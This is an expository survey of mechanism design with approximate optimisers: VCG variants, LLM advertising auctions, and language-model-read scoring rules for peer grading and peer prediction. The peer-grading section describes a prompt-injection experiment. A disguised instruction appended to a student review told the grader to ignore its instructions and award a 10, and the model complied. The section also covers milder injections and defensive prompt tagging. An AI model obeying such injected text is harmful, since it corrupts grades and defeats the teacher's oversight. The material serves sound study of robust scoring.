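Nisan and Ronen prove that, apart from ties, a truthful combinatorial auction with VCG payments must optimise exactly over some fixed list of allocations. They regard this as bad news because a mechanism whose list leaves out useful allocations will sometimes deny an item to the only bidder who wants it. If each bidder wants exactly what she would get in an allocation that isn't on the list, the mechanism has to choose a different one, so someone misses an item that nobody else wants.

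The value lost by choosing from a short list of allocations depends on what is for sale. For $n$ bidders and many identical items, Dobzinski and Nisan (2014), in *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, divide the items into about $n^2$ equal bundles and find the best way to hand out whole bundles. This achieves at least half the optimal value. The proof, in outline, starts from the best unrestricted allocation. If the bidder with the most items accounts for at least half the value, giving her everything is enough. Otherwise the other bidders account for more than half, and her items can be used to round their shares up to whole bundles. Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that doing better than half with VCG payments can take exponentially many questions about the bidders' values, even with two bidders.

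The losses are larger when the items differ. Selling everything to one of $k$ bidders guarantees only $1/k$ of the optimum, and *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) reports that years of research had improved on this dependence on $k$ only for identical items. *Boost+* (2026) still applies the method to blockchains, where traders bid to influence the next block of transactions. Simulating every possible block would take too long, so an algorithm picks the best from a fixed set. The auction is truthful only if the bids don't influence which blocks are in the set.

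In *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham keep the greedy algorithm and change the payments. Their method is for bidders who each want one particular bundle. It needs a *monotone* allocation rule, under which a winner would still win if she bid more or asked for fewer items. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. As in a second-price auction, her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays.

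Serving the highest bid first is monotone. Bidder 2 now has to pay 10 to win A, so she no longer gains by lying, but the optimiser's mistake also goes uncorrected and the total stays at 10. Lehmann and colleagues suggest a better order, which ranks bids after dividing each by the square root of the number of items requested. This puts bidders 2 and 3 first. With $m$ items, this order achieves at least $1/\sqrt m$ of the optimum, about the best that any fast algorithm can guarantee under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

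The method can fail once a bidder is interested in two bundles. Lehmann and colleagues consider a greedy rule that ranks bids by price per item. Red bids 10 for item A. Green wants either item B or both items. He gets both if he bids more than 20 for the pair, and only B if he bids less. The price of each outcome can't depend on Green's bids, or he would choose whichever bids made it cheapest. Truthfulness requires him to be indifferent between the outcomes when he values the pair at exactly 20, so the pair must cost $20-v_B$ more than B alone, where $v_B$ is his value for B. This difference is 19 if he values B at 1 and 11 if he values it at 9. No fixed prices satisfy both, so no payment rule can make this algorithm truthful.

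Nisan and Ronen's proposal lets bidders correct the optimiser openly. Each bidder submits her values and an *appeal*, a small program that generates alternative inputs for the algorithm. The auctioneer tries all the alternatives, keeps the allocation with the highest total value according to the original bids, and charges VCG payments. Bidder 2 can report 9 and use her appeal to have the algorithm also run with her bid set to 11. She gets every benefit the lie would have given her, and the auctioneer discards the alternative if it would lower that total.

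This guarantee is weaker than truthfulness. A bidder who has studied only the algorithm knows of no reason to lie, but one who can predict other bidders' appeals might. The auctioneer also has to limit how long each appeal can run. Writing an appeal should be easier for software agents than for the human bidders Nisan and Ronen had in mind.

In the three-bidder example, the methods compare as follows. The last column shows bidder 2's gain from bidding 11.

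| Mechanism | Truthful winners | Payments | Total value | Gain from the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact VCG | 2 and 3 | 1 each | 18 | 0 |
| Greedy, VCG payments | 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Sell A and B together | 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Greedy, lowest winning bid | 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Square-root order, lowest winning bid | 2 and 3 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Greedy with bidder 2's appeal, VCG payments | 2 and 3 | 1 each | 18 | 0 |

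*Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) gives a general way to turn any allocation algorithm for maximising total value into a truthful mechanism, without looking inside the algorithm. The designer must know the distribution of bidders' values, and honesty is best only on average over the rivals' values. Each bidder loses at most $\varepsilon$ in expected value compared with the original algorithm, and the running time is polynomial in the number of bidders and $1/\varepsilon$. The conversion replaces each bidder's values with substitutes before running the algorithm, chosen so that she has no reason to misreport. The designer can only estimate by sampling how well each substitute would serve her, and errors in those estimates can create new reasons to lie. A *Bernoulli factory* avoids this by using the samples to make a random choice with exactly the right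 probabilities, without calculating them.

In a 2012 paper cited by *On Black-Box Transformations in Downward-Closed Environments* (2017), Chawla, Immorlica and Lucier proved that no conversion of this kind can both make honesty the best strategy against all rival bids and preserve an algorithm's worst-case performance. For some other goals, such as finishing a set of jobs as early as possible, even the average-case version is impossible.

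### Auctions for text written by language models

An advertiser might pay to influence what a chatbot writes. Exact VCG is infeasible here too, because the set of possible replies is far too large to search.

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, auction the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid $b_i$. At each step its model gives a distribution $p_i$ over the next token, and the auction combines these into one distribution $q$. An advertiser prefers $q$ to $q'$ if, for every token, $q$ is at least as close to $p_i$ and deviates from it in the same direction. The auction is monotone if a higher bid never makes the result worse for the bidder:

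$$q(b_i,\mathbf b_{-i})\;\succeq_i\; q(b_i',\mathbf b_{-i})\quad\text{whenever } b_i\ge b_i'.$$

Averaging the distributions in proportion to the bids meets this condition, but averaging their logarithms does not. Suppose two advertisers want three tokens to have probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, the logarithmic rule gives the first token a probability of 0.56, although both advertisers want 0.5. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero to match its rival's therefore moves that token's probability away from its own target.

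With a monotone rule, Dütting and colleagues can charge a version of the second price. Suppose an airline wants the next token to be "fly" and a resort that bids 1 wants "stay". The auctioneer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "stay" if the resort's share of the bids exceeds that number, and "fly" otherwise. If the draw is 0.6, the airline needs to bid at least 0.67 to get its token, so an airline that bids 1 pays 0.67.

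Monotonicity is a property of the averaging formula, so it holds however badly the models write, but it does depend on advertisers supplying honest models. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows the models and that advertisers couldn't gain by misstating them. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption. For example, suppose one advertiser wants two tokens with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), a rival wants (0.2, 0.8), and each bids 1. The average is (0.4, 0.6). If the first advertiser instead submits a model with probabilities (1, 0), the average becomes (0.6, 0.4), exactly its true preference. Its expected payment rises from 0.08 to 0.15, but no honest bid, however high, could have bought that result.

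Soumalias and colleagues also point out that an advertiser can pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the token that names the airline. Auctioning longer pieces of text reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) uses a separate auction for each segment, designed to be truthful within that segment. This leaves open whether an advertiser could gain by misreporting in one segment to influence the next.

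Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, auctions whole replies. A language model writes $M$ candidate replies, and each advertiser reports a reward $r_i(y)$ for every candidate $y$. The mechanism then picks one at random with probability

$$\pi(y_j)\;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y_j)\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the platform's ordinary model, $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that wrote the candidates, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the platform favours ordinary replies over the advertisers' wishes. This amounts to the restricted-range method applied to lotteries. The candidates are the fixed list, and the formula gives the exact best lottery over them, counting both the advertisers' rewards and closeness to the ordinary model.

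Matching payments leave a truthful advertiser with an expected utility of $\tau\log\sum_j \pi_{-i}(y_j)\exp(r_i(y_j)/\tau)$, where $\pi_{-i}$ is the lottery without its reports. Suppose $\tau=1$ and there is one advertiser and two candidates, which would be equally likely without its reports. One candidate mentions the brand and is worth 2 to the advertiser, and the other is worth 0. If the advertiser reports truthfully, the brand appears with probability 0.88 and its utility is 1.43. If it claims a value of 4 for the brand mention, the probability rises to 0.98, but the higher payment reduces its utility to 1.36.

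Soumalias and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for any set of candidates, so a weak generating model doesn't give advertisers a reason to lie. If neither candidate mentioned the brand, the advertiser would get nothing, but lying wouldn't help. For the same reason, errors in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ or $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ don't make lying worthwhile, as long as the advertisers' reports don't affect them.

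The value of the replies does depend on the model. The lottery approaches the platform's ideal only as $M$ grows. In 1,250 runs with Llama 2 7B and two advertisers, candidates from the ordinary model rarely mentioned either brand, and generating more of them didn't increase the advertisers' rewards. Adding short descriptions of the advertisers to the prompt fixed this, and four candidates then came closer to the ideal than 20 had before. Revenue also grew with the number of candidates.

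Advertisers write the descriptions, however, and this leaves a gap in the guarantee. The theorem covers reports about a given set of candidates, but a description changes that set. Soumalias and colleagues say that descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify, but the payments don't enforce this.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, use VCG payments but accept that the mechanism will be only approximately truthful. In their example, restaurants pay for prominence in the replies of a food-court assistant. The platform periodically searches for the mix of prominence levels with the highest total value to restaurants and users. Evaluating a mix means generating many replies, so the search is approximate. How far the mechanism falls short of truthfulness depends on the error of this search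 and on the error in estimating $W_{-i}$, the total value without a given restaurant. To save money, the platform estimates $W_{-i}$ with data from the main search. A restaurant's reports can influence that search, so they may affect the estimate of $W_{-i}$, which exact VCG keeps out of the restaurant's control.

The platform also uses language models to estimate how much each reply is worth to each restaurant and to the user. Errors in estimating the user's values make replies worse but give no restaurant a reason to lie. However, if the model misjudges a restaurant's values by up to $\delta$, that restaurant could gain up to $2\delta$ by distorting what it tells the model, even with a perfect search. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for a mechanism that learns preferences from feedback.

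## Scoring written reports with a language model as reader

In the advertising auctions, a restaurant could gain by distorting the text a model uses to estimate the restaurant's values. A student in a peer-graded course submits only text, so she has more opportunity to do this. How much she can gain depends on what the teacher asks the language model to do with her review.

### Asking the model for a grade

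In the simplest design, the model receives the student's review and the teacher's review of the same homework and grades the student's review out of 10. Wu and Hartline tried to cheat such a grader by adding a paragraph to the end of a student's review, disguised as a system-level instruction, that told the model to ignore its other instructions and give a 10. The model wrote that the student had missed the faults the teacher found and that a 10 wasn't warranted, but gave the 10 anyway, citing the instruction.

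They next put tags around the student's review, warned the model that it might contain tricks and set the grade for any detected trick at zero. GPT-4 then easily caught the first instruction. A milder instruction asked for a slightly higher grade and said the request was not malicious. It mostly went undetected and raised one review's grade from 4 to 6. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, reports average gains of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 in three classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model recognised only a tiny fraction of the altered reviews as malicious.

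Newer models may well catch that wording too, but the designer would still have no limit on how much another trick could raise a score, because a direct grader can in principle give full marks to any text. Xu and colleagues later found that even rephrasing can change a language-model judge's scores.

### Splitting the task into smaller questions

In ElicitationGPT, Wu and Hartline's own peer-grading system, the model only lists claims and marks both reviews against them, as in the base-case example. A proper scoring rule, rather than the model, turns those marks into a score.

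Lu and colleagues run the system with Gemini 2.5 models. To make the list, the model extracts every evaluative statement from the teacher's reviews of one assignment and writes the opposite of each, pairing "the proof is clear" with "the proof is unclear", for example. It then groups these pairs into 10 to 12 *summary points*. Without the pairing, praise and criticism of the same thing could end up as two points. The model reads the teacher's and the student's reviews in separate calls. The *prior* for a point is the share of submissions where the teacher's mark on it is 1, and the rule treats a student who doesn't mention the point as reporting the prior.

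The questions are all about the content of a text in the prompt, so answering them doesn't require checking whether the proof is right.

The system also relies on the assumption that, on each point, a student is either certain of the answer or believes exactly the prior. Lu and colleagues call this *know-it-or-not* and base it on their data, in which reviews either take a clear position or offer no information. The assumption is plausible for a missing base case, which a reader either spots or doesn't, but less plausible for a subtle gap in a proof.

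### The V-shaped rule

Most of the results below use one particular rule. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for scoring rules that give an agent a reason to gather information as well as to report it honestly. If scores must stay between 0 and 1 and the agent either does the work or doesn't, the best choice is the *V-shaped rule*. For a point with prior $p\le 1/2$, and with $\bot$ for "don't know" or no mention, it is

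$$S(1,\theta)=\frac12+\frac{\theta-p}{2(1-p)},\qquad S(0,\theta)=\frac12-\frac{\theta-p}{2(1-p)},\qquad S(\bot,\theta)=\frac12.$$

For $p>1/2$, the roles of 0 and 1 swap. Suppose the running-time analysis is correct in 20% of submissions. The scores are then:

| Student's review | Analysis correct | Analysis wrong | Average at the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is correct | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
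| Doesn't say | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is wrong | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

A student scores highest for correctly making the surprising claim and zero for wrongly making the expected one. An honest student's expected score is lowest when her belief equals the prior and rises as her belief moves away in either direction, which gives the rule its name.

Implementations should use the formula rather than the table of values that Wu and Hartline printed in June 2024 and Wu's thesis repeats, because the table swaps two entries. It gives 0 to a student who wrongly says the analysis is correct and 0.375 to one who wrongly says it is incorrect. The rule isn't proper with these values, because a student who had read nothing could call every running-time analysis incorrect and expect $0.8\times0.625+0.2\times0.375=0.575$, more than the 0.5 for admitting ignorance. The formula in Lu and colleagues' paper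 gives the correct values, as does the general formula elsewhere in the thesis.

Under the correct, V-shaped rule, a student who reads the submission expects a score of $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.625=0.7$, a gain of 0.2 over one who doesn't. Under the quadratic score the gain is only 0.16, because "don't know" already earns 0.84. But the V-shaped rule doesn't discourage guessing, because a student who knows nothing expects 0.5 whatever she writes.

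The rule also gives bad incentives when a student is partly sure, which the know-it-or-not assumption rules out. Suppose 75% of submissions in a class have a correct base case, and a student is 70% sure that this one does. The V-shaped rule rewards her for reporting which side of the prior her belief is on, and it is slightly below. Her expected score is 0.47 if she writes that the base case is correct, 0.50 if she leaves it out, and 0.53 if she writes that it is wrong, even though she thinks it is probably correct. Wu suggests that a rubric could attach probabilities to phrases, such as 80% to "likely incorrect". The student could then write "probably correct", have the model read it as 70%, and expect 0.53 for an honest report.

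### What a misreading can and cannot do

If the language model reads every report perfectly, the system is proper because the scoring rule is proper. This guarantee may fail when a student writes a report designed to be misread.

Start with one who hasn't opened the submission. She can write anything, including hidden instructions, and the reader may make any errors at all. Wu and Hartline prove that she still can't expect more than she would get for a correctly read "don't know". Let $\hat r$ be the mark the reader gives her text on some point and $\hat\theta$ the recorded mark for the teacher. She knows nothing about this submission, so neither her text nor $\hat r$ carries any information about $\hat\theta$, which is 1 with probability $p$. For every possible value of $\hat r$,

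$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta\sim p}\big[S(\hat r,\hat\theta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\theta\sim p}\big[S(p,\hat\theta)\big],$$

because the rule is proper and $p$ is the right belief for someone who knows nothing. The inequality holds for each $\hat r$, so it also holds on average over whatever the reader does. Even a student who could dictate her own marks would gain nothing from it.

Errors in reading the teacher's reviews don't matter here either, because the prior comes from the same recorded marks that the rule uses for scoring. The proof does require the model to read the student's and teacher's reviews separately. If one call showed the model both reviews, a student could add an instruction to copy the teacher's marks. At a prior of 0.2, this would raise her expected score from 0.5 to 0.7 even if she hadn't read the homework. The theorem also requires that she have no information about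 the homework, so it doesn't apply to a student who knows that the author usually gets full marks.

The same argument works for a student who does know something, with her belief $q$ in place of $p$. A misreading only turns her report into some other report, and under a proper rule no other report has a higher expected score than her honest one. So no text, however the model misreads it, can earn her a higher expected score than her honest report would if the model read it correctly. By lying, she can therefore gain at most what she would expect to lose from the model misreading her honest report.

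Wu uses this kind of error model to prove an approximate guarantee for reviews that express any degree of confidence. If the reader's expected error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every honest report, the system is proper to within $2\varepsilon$. This is because, under a proper rule with scores from 0 to 1, moving an honest report by $\varepsilon$ lowers the student's expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$.

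The number matches the general $2\varepsilon$ bound, but the requirement is much weaker. The general bound requires a component that is accurate on every text anyone could submit, whereas here the reader only has to be accurate on honest reviews, which developers can collect and test. Even completely misreading a strange text does no harm as long as the reader interprets honest reviews accurately. This is the main advantage over a direct grader, which could give a strange text full marks.

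However, the guarantee covers only the marks, not the prose. A student who has read the submission could skip the review and write instructions telling the model which marks to record. She would do best to list the true marks, so the marks would be honest and she would earn full credit, but the classmate who was supposed to learn from the review would get nothing useful.

### A reader that reverses what it reads

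The model may sometimes reverse an answer, for example by misreading a double negative. Lu and colleagues state a theorem for this case, which they credit to Wu and Hartline. They call a reader *non-inverting* if it reverses any given report less than half the time. The theorem shows that ElicitationGPT is proper with such a reader, assuming the reader interprets the teacher's reviews perfectly. Honesty would then be exactly optimal even if the reader reversed each report 40% of the time.

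Whether honest reporting remains the best strategy depends on the scoring rule. Suppose half of all submissions have a correct base case, and a student knows that the one she is reviewing does. If she says so, the reader inverts her claim 40% of the time. Under the V-shaped rule, honesty is still best because she expects 0.6 for the truth, 0.5 for not mentioning the base case, and 0.4 for claiming it is wrong. Under the quadratic score, she also expects 0.6 for the truth, but not mentioning the base case guarantees 0.75, so she scores better by leaving it out.

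Under the V-shaped rule, everything depends on one number. For a given text, let $x$ be the chance that the reader marks it 1 minus the chance that it marks it 0. A student with belief $q$ then expects

$$\frac12+x\cdot\frac{q-p}{2(1-p)}.$$

She wants $x$ as high as possible if she knows the point holds, and as low as possible if she knows it fails. If the reader interprets an honest claim correctly more than half the time, $x$ is positive when the point holds and negative when it fails. A correctly read "don't know" gives $x=0$, so it is always worse for her than an honest claim read this reliably.

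The quadratic score fails because "don't know" can be nearly as good as a right answer, and then a small risk of inversion is enough to make a student stay silent. The problem is worst for the likelier answer. With the running-time example, where the prior is 0.2, the two rules compare as follows:

| | V-shaped | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from reading the submission | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Expected loss from guessing the likelier answer | 0 | 0.04 |
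| Inversion rate above which silence beats honesty, analysis correct | 50% | 64% |
| Inversion rate above which silence beats honesty, analysis wrong | 50% | 4% |

Four in five submissions have a wrong analysis. For those submissions, an informed student already has a reason to say nothing under the quadratic score if the reader inverts one claim in 20.

Lu and colleagues and Wu both state the theorem without restricting the rule. But Wu explains the "don't know" case by saying that its expected score is one half however the model reads it, which is true of the V-shaped rule but not of the quadratic one. Only V-shaped rules can tolerate every inversion rate up to one half. At a rate of exactly one half, an honest claim's expected score is the average of the right and wrong scores, so silence must score no more than this average, whether the point holds or fails. But for a student at the prior,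 properness requires silence to score at least as much as either claim. Both conditions can hold only if all three reports have the same expected score at the prior. The rule must then be V-shaped, apart from the scale of the scores and an added amount that depends only on the teacher's mark.

A designer therefore has to trade off punishing guesses against tolerating very poor readers. For example, if she is confident that the reader inverts at most 10% of claims, she can use any proper rule in which silence earns at most 0.9 times the score for a right answer plus 0.1 times the score for a wrong one. Such a rule can still penalise guessing a little.

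Even with the V-shaped rule, a reader's errors can also make silence score better than honesty. Suppose the reader inverts 40% of explicit claims, and marks a review that doesn't mention the point as 1 in 49% of cases and as "not mentioned" in the rest. This reader meets the condition in Lu and colleagues' definition, but a student who knows that the point holds expects 0.6 for saying so and about 0.75 for leaving it out. The theorem therefore needs another condition, that an honest claim shifts the reading further in its own direction than silence does. Lu and colleagues' prompt for reading reviews is somewhat concerning because it tells the model to "avoid selecting 'Neither' whenever possible". However, a reader would have to be very bad at interpreting explicit claims for this to matter. If it inverts only 10% of them, honesty earns 0.9 and silence still earns about 0.75.

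Lu and colleagues run their models at temperature 0, so the inversion rate is an average over wordings. A 40% rate would mean that the model always inverts some wordings and never inverts others. A student who learned which were which would do best to pick a wording that the model reads correctly, because the correct marks earn her the most.

### When the model misreads the teacher

The inversion theorem assumes that the teacher's marks are right. Lu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that teachers' reviews often state their opinions clearly. Wu drops it and shows that the average of V-shaped rules is proper to within $4\varepsilon$ if the reader of student reviews is non-inverting and the chance of recording a wrong mark is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the true answer. This bound doesn't grow with the number of summary points.

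This bound is often pessimistic. Suppose the model reads the teacher with the error rates used earlier for recording forecast events, 5% false positives and 15% false negatives, and that these rates are the same for every submission. If the running-time analysis is correct in 20% of submissions, it will be recorded as correct in 21%. A student who knows the analysis is correct expects it to be recorded as correct with 85% probability, and a student who knows it is wrong expects this with 5% probability. These beliefs are still on opposite sides of the 21% prior, so both students should tell the truth. By contrast, the same errors made a forecaster shade her report from 90% to 77% under the quadratic score.

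The V-shaped rule avoids this because it uses only which side of the prior a report falls on, and the system computes the prior from the same faulty record. Honesty stops being exactly optimal only if the errors vary between submissions and the student can tell which submissions the model is likely to misread. For example, she might know that her teacher turns sarcastic about particularly bad proofs.

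### Matching the teacher's grades

A score can be proper whether it weights points equally or unequally, so properness alone doesn't make it sensible. Averaging the V-shaped rule across points gives a remark about layout as much weight as one about a fatal error if their priors are the same. Lu and colleagues' Aligned Scoring Rule fits the scores to the grades teachers gave the student reviews.

For each summary point, the rule has six values, one for each combination of the student's mark (1, 0 or not mentioned) and the teacher's (1 or 0). An optimiser chooses the values that minimise the squared difference from the teachers' grades, subject to two constraints. A student who knows the answer must do best by giving it, and a student whose belief matches the prior must do best by saying "don't know". The constraints are linear in the six values, so the problem is convex and gradient descent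 can solve it. The system fits the rule on the other reviews of the assignment so that a student can't influence the rule that scores her.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 516 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes. The aligned scores had a correlation of 0.717 with the teachers' grades. The correlation was 0.294 for the best unaligned version, the average of V-shaped rules, and 0.213 for a version that scores each student only on the point where she expects to do best. On the 10-point grading scale, the aligned rule had a mean squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average grade. The average of V-shaped rules had an error of 9.54, but it had not been fitted to the scale.

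Direct grading with Gemini 2.5 had a correlation of 0.554 with the teachers' grades. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini hadn't seen any of those grades, but it suggests that a teacher can use a proper scoring rule without giving up agreement with her own judgement.

Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with incentives. The optimiser can add to the score any amount that depends only on the teacher's marks without changing what a student should write. If reviews of good homework tend to get better grades, adding such an amount raises the correlation, and the fit can learn to do this from other students' reviews of the same submission. A score based only on the teacher's marks would be proper but would give nobody a reason to read the homework. Lu and colleagues find that the fitted score hardly depends on the student's report for points about clarity, but depends on it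 much more for points about correctness. Checking how well the scores rank different reviews of the same submission would separate the two effects.

The aligned rule keeps some of the guarantees. It is proper with a perfect reader, and an ignorant student can't do better than answering "don't know", because the optimiser imposes both conditions directly. But it isn't safe from inversions, since the constraints don't force the fitted values into a V shape, and the quadratic score satisfies them too. The designer could add the limit on the score for silence described above, set for the inversion rate she expects. That limit is also linear, so the problem would stay convex, though the fit to the teachers' grades might get worse.

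All of these versions need a teacher to review every submission on which students are scored. In the two classes, teachers wrote 148 reviews so that the system could score 516 student reviews. Without a reference review, a student's report can only be compared with another student's.

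## Rewarding a report for how well it predicts another

Paying two students whenever their reviews agree would not replace the teacher's review. Suppose one proof in ten has a faulty base case and each student judges it correctly 80% of the time. If a student thinks she has found a fault, there is still a 62% chance that her classmate will call the base case correct, because faults are rare and she may be mistaken. She is therefore more likely to be paid if she doesn't report the fault.

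Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoid this problem with a method now known as *peer prediction*. The system turns each report into a forecast of the other report, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of "faulty" becomes a 38% forecast that the classmate will also report a fault, and a report of "correct" becomes a 22% forecast. The student who found a fault believes the chance is 38%, so her honest report produces the forecast she would want to submit. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each rater does best by being honest if the others are honest. The designer can scale the payments to compensate raters for the effort of reading carefully.

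The method requires different observations to imply different forecasts, and the designer must know the joint distribution of reports to calculate those forecasts.

Most of the work below uses the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is strictly proper, and its unit is the *nat*. Suppose half of all base cases are correct and each student judges them correctly 90% of the time, so two honest students agree 82% of the time. An honest student then expects a score of −0.47, and a student who reports the opposite of what she found expects −1.44. A forecast of 50%, the best anyone can do without reading, scores −0.69.

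Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though. If both students call every base case correct without reading anything, each scores $\ln 0.82=-0.20$, more than honest students score. If both invert every judgement, they score the same as honest students.

### Letting a language model make the forecast

For yes-or-no answers, a designer who doesn't know the joint distribution can estimate it from many similar tasks. Another option is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which also asks each rater to predict how the others will answer. Neither approach suits free text, because nobody can write down a distribution over whole reviews.

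A language model already assigns probabilities to text, so Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use one to make the forecast. Their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) puts one reviewer's text $x_i$ in the prompt and scores her by the log probability that the model gives to another reviewer's text $x_j$:

$$\text{score}_i=\log Q(x_j\mid x_i).$$

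The theorem needs $Q$ to be close to the true distribution $P$. Lu and colleagues measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

which is the log score a forecaster expects to lose by forecasting $Q$ when the truth is $P$. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the students really agree 82% of the time and the model forecasts 70%, the divergence is 0.04. The assumption is that, for every honest review $x$, the divergence between $P(\cdot\mid x)$ and $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and that all the reviewers know this.

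Suppose a reviewer's honest review is $x$ and she submits $r$. If the other reviewer is honest, her expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_j\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log Q(x_j\mid r)\big]=-H(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid r)\big),$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of $P(\cdot\mid x)$, the uncertainty that remains about the other review. She can't change $H(x)$. Since a divergence is never negative, no submission can earn her more than $-H(x)$, however the model interprets it. Honesty earns her at least $-H(x)-\varepsilon$, so misreporting gains at most $\varepsilon$.

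This is half the general $2\varepsilon$ bound, because a dishonest review can't earn more than an honest review would earn with a perfect model, no matter how the model misreads it. As with Wu and Hartline's peer-grading system, the model only has to be accurate on honest reviews.

This protection depends on $Q$ being a probability distribution. Lu and colleagues also offer a version for models whose probabilities aren't available. It breaks the other review into separate judgements, asks a model to rate from −3 to 3 how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each one, and adds up the ratings. The ratings don't have to sum to a fixed total, and the first review loses no points for judgements that the other reviewer didn't make. A reviewer could therefore list every common criticism and collect points for the ones that match, so I would not use this version to pay anyone.

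### When skimming pays

*Mutual information* measures how much one report reveals about another:

$$I(X_i;X_j)=\sum_{x_i,x_j}P(x_i,x_j)\log\frac{P(x_i,x_j)}{P(x_i)\,P(x_j)}.$$

The mutual information between $X_i$ and $X_j$ equals the average improvement in log score from seeing $X_i$ before forecasting $X_j$. For the two students who agree 82% of the time, it is $0.69-0.47=0.22$ nats.

Lu and colleagues let a reviewer ignore the paper, skim it or read it fully, where a full read reveals everything a skim does and more. Let $X_i^\ell$ be what a skim reveals. An honest reviewer who reads fully then outscores a skimmer by at least

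$$I(X_i;X_j\mid X_i^\ell)-\varepsilon,$$

where the first term is the information that the full read adds about the other review. She outscores someone who ignores the paper by at least $I(X_i;X_j)-\varepsilon$.

Suppose a skim reveals 1.5 nats about the other review and a full read reveals 2.0. Skimming costs the reviewer \$10 of her time and reading costs \$40. With a perfect model, the designer has to pay \$60 per nat, since the extra 0.5 nats must cover the extra \$30. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, a reviewer can gain at most \$6 at that rate by skimming or misreporting. The designer can remove the gain from skimming by paying slightly more than \$75 per nat, because even the guaranteed difference of 0.4 nats then covers the \$30. But a reviewer who has read the paper might still gain up to \$7.50 by misreporting what she found.

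Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5, no payment rate guarantees effort, because the skimmer may have the higher score, in which case raising the rate only increases her advantage. In the example of the two students, suppose the model overconfidently forecasts 99% agreement when the true figure is 82%. Its divergence from the truth is 0.37 nats, more than the 0.22 nats that reading adds. An honest student who has read the proof then expects a score of −0.84, while one who writes an empty review that the model correctly treats as uninformative gets −0.69.

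Small errors per token can easily add up to this size, because the KL divergence for a whole review is the sum of the average divergences for each token, given the tokens before it. A model that gives 43% and 57% to two equally likely tokens has a divergence of about 0.01 on that token. Over 500 tokens, such errors add up to 5 nats, ten times what the full read adds in the example. At \$60 per nat, the guarantee would then allow a gain of \$300 on a job that costs the reviewer \$40.

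The real gain is probably much smaller, because errors that affect every report equally, such as underestimating how often reviewers use bullet points, cancel out. But a designer would struggle to measure how much cancels, because the log scores of real reviews give only the sum of entropy and divergence, and nobody knows the entropy of peer reviews.

Lu and colleagues reduce the problem by having a language model rewrite both reviews in a standard format before scoring. This shortens the text to be predicted and removes differences in style.

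### Discounting what the abstract already reveals

A reviewer can predict much of another review from the abstract alone. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a variant that puts a synopsis $\theta$, such as the abstract, in the prompt next to her review, so the score becomes $\log Q(x_j\mid x_i,\theta)$. She then gains nothing by repeating the synopsis. If the synopsis contains exactly what a skim would reveal, skimming scores no better than ignoring the paper, and a full read still adds 0.5 nats.

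The variant does make it more expensive to motivate effort. Someone who ignores the paper now scores as well as a skimmer at no cost, so the payment for the 0.5 nats must cover the full \$40 cost of reading. This raises the required rate from \$60 to \$80 per nat, and the possible gain from deviating at $\varepsilon=0.1$ from \$6 to \$8.

Lu and colleagues tested both mechanisms on reviews from the 2020 ICLR machine-learning conference, using Llama 2 70B to estimate the probabilities. In each of 500 trials, they replaced a human review with one a language model had written from the paper and recorded the change in score.

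| Replacement written by | Mechanism | Average loss (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPPM | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 | GPPM | 2.9 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | with abstract | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 | with abstract | 5.4 | 14.7 |

Including the abstract makes the GPT-4 reviews easier to tell apart from the human ones, but the score of a single review is still very noisy. If the changes are roughly normal, as Lu and colleagues find, the GPT-4 review scores higher than the human one 44% of the time under GPPM and 36% of the time with the abstract. A designer would need about 135 reviews under GPPM, or 20 with the abstract, for the human average to be higher with 95% probability. Current models write better reviews than GPT-4 did, so the difference may be smaller today.

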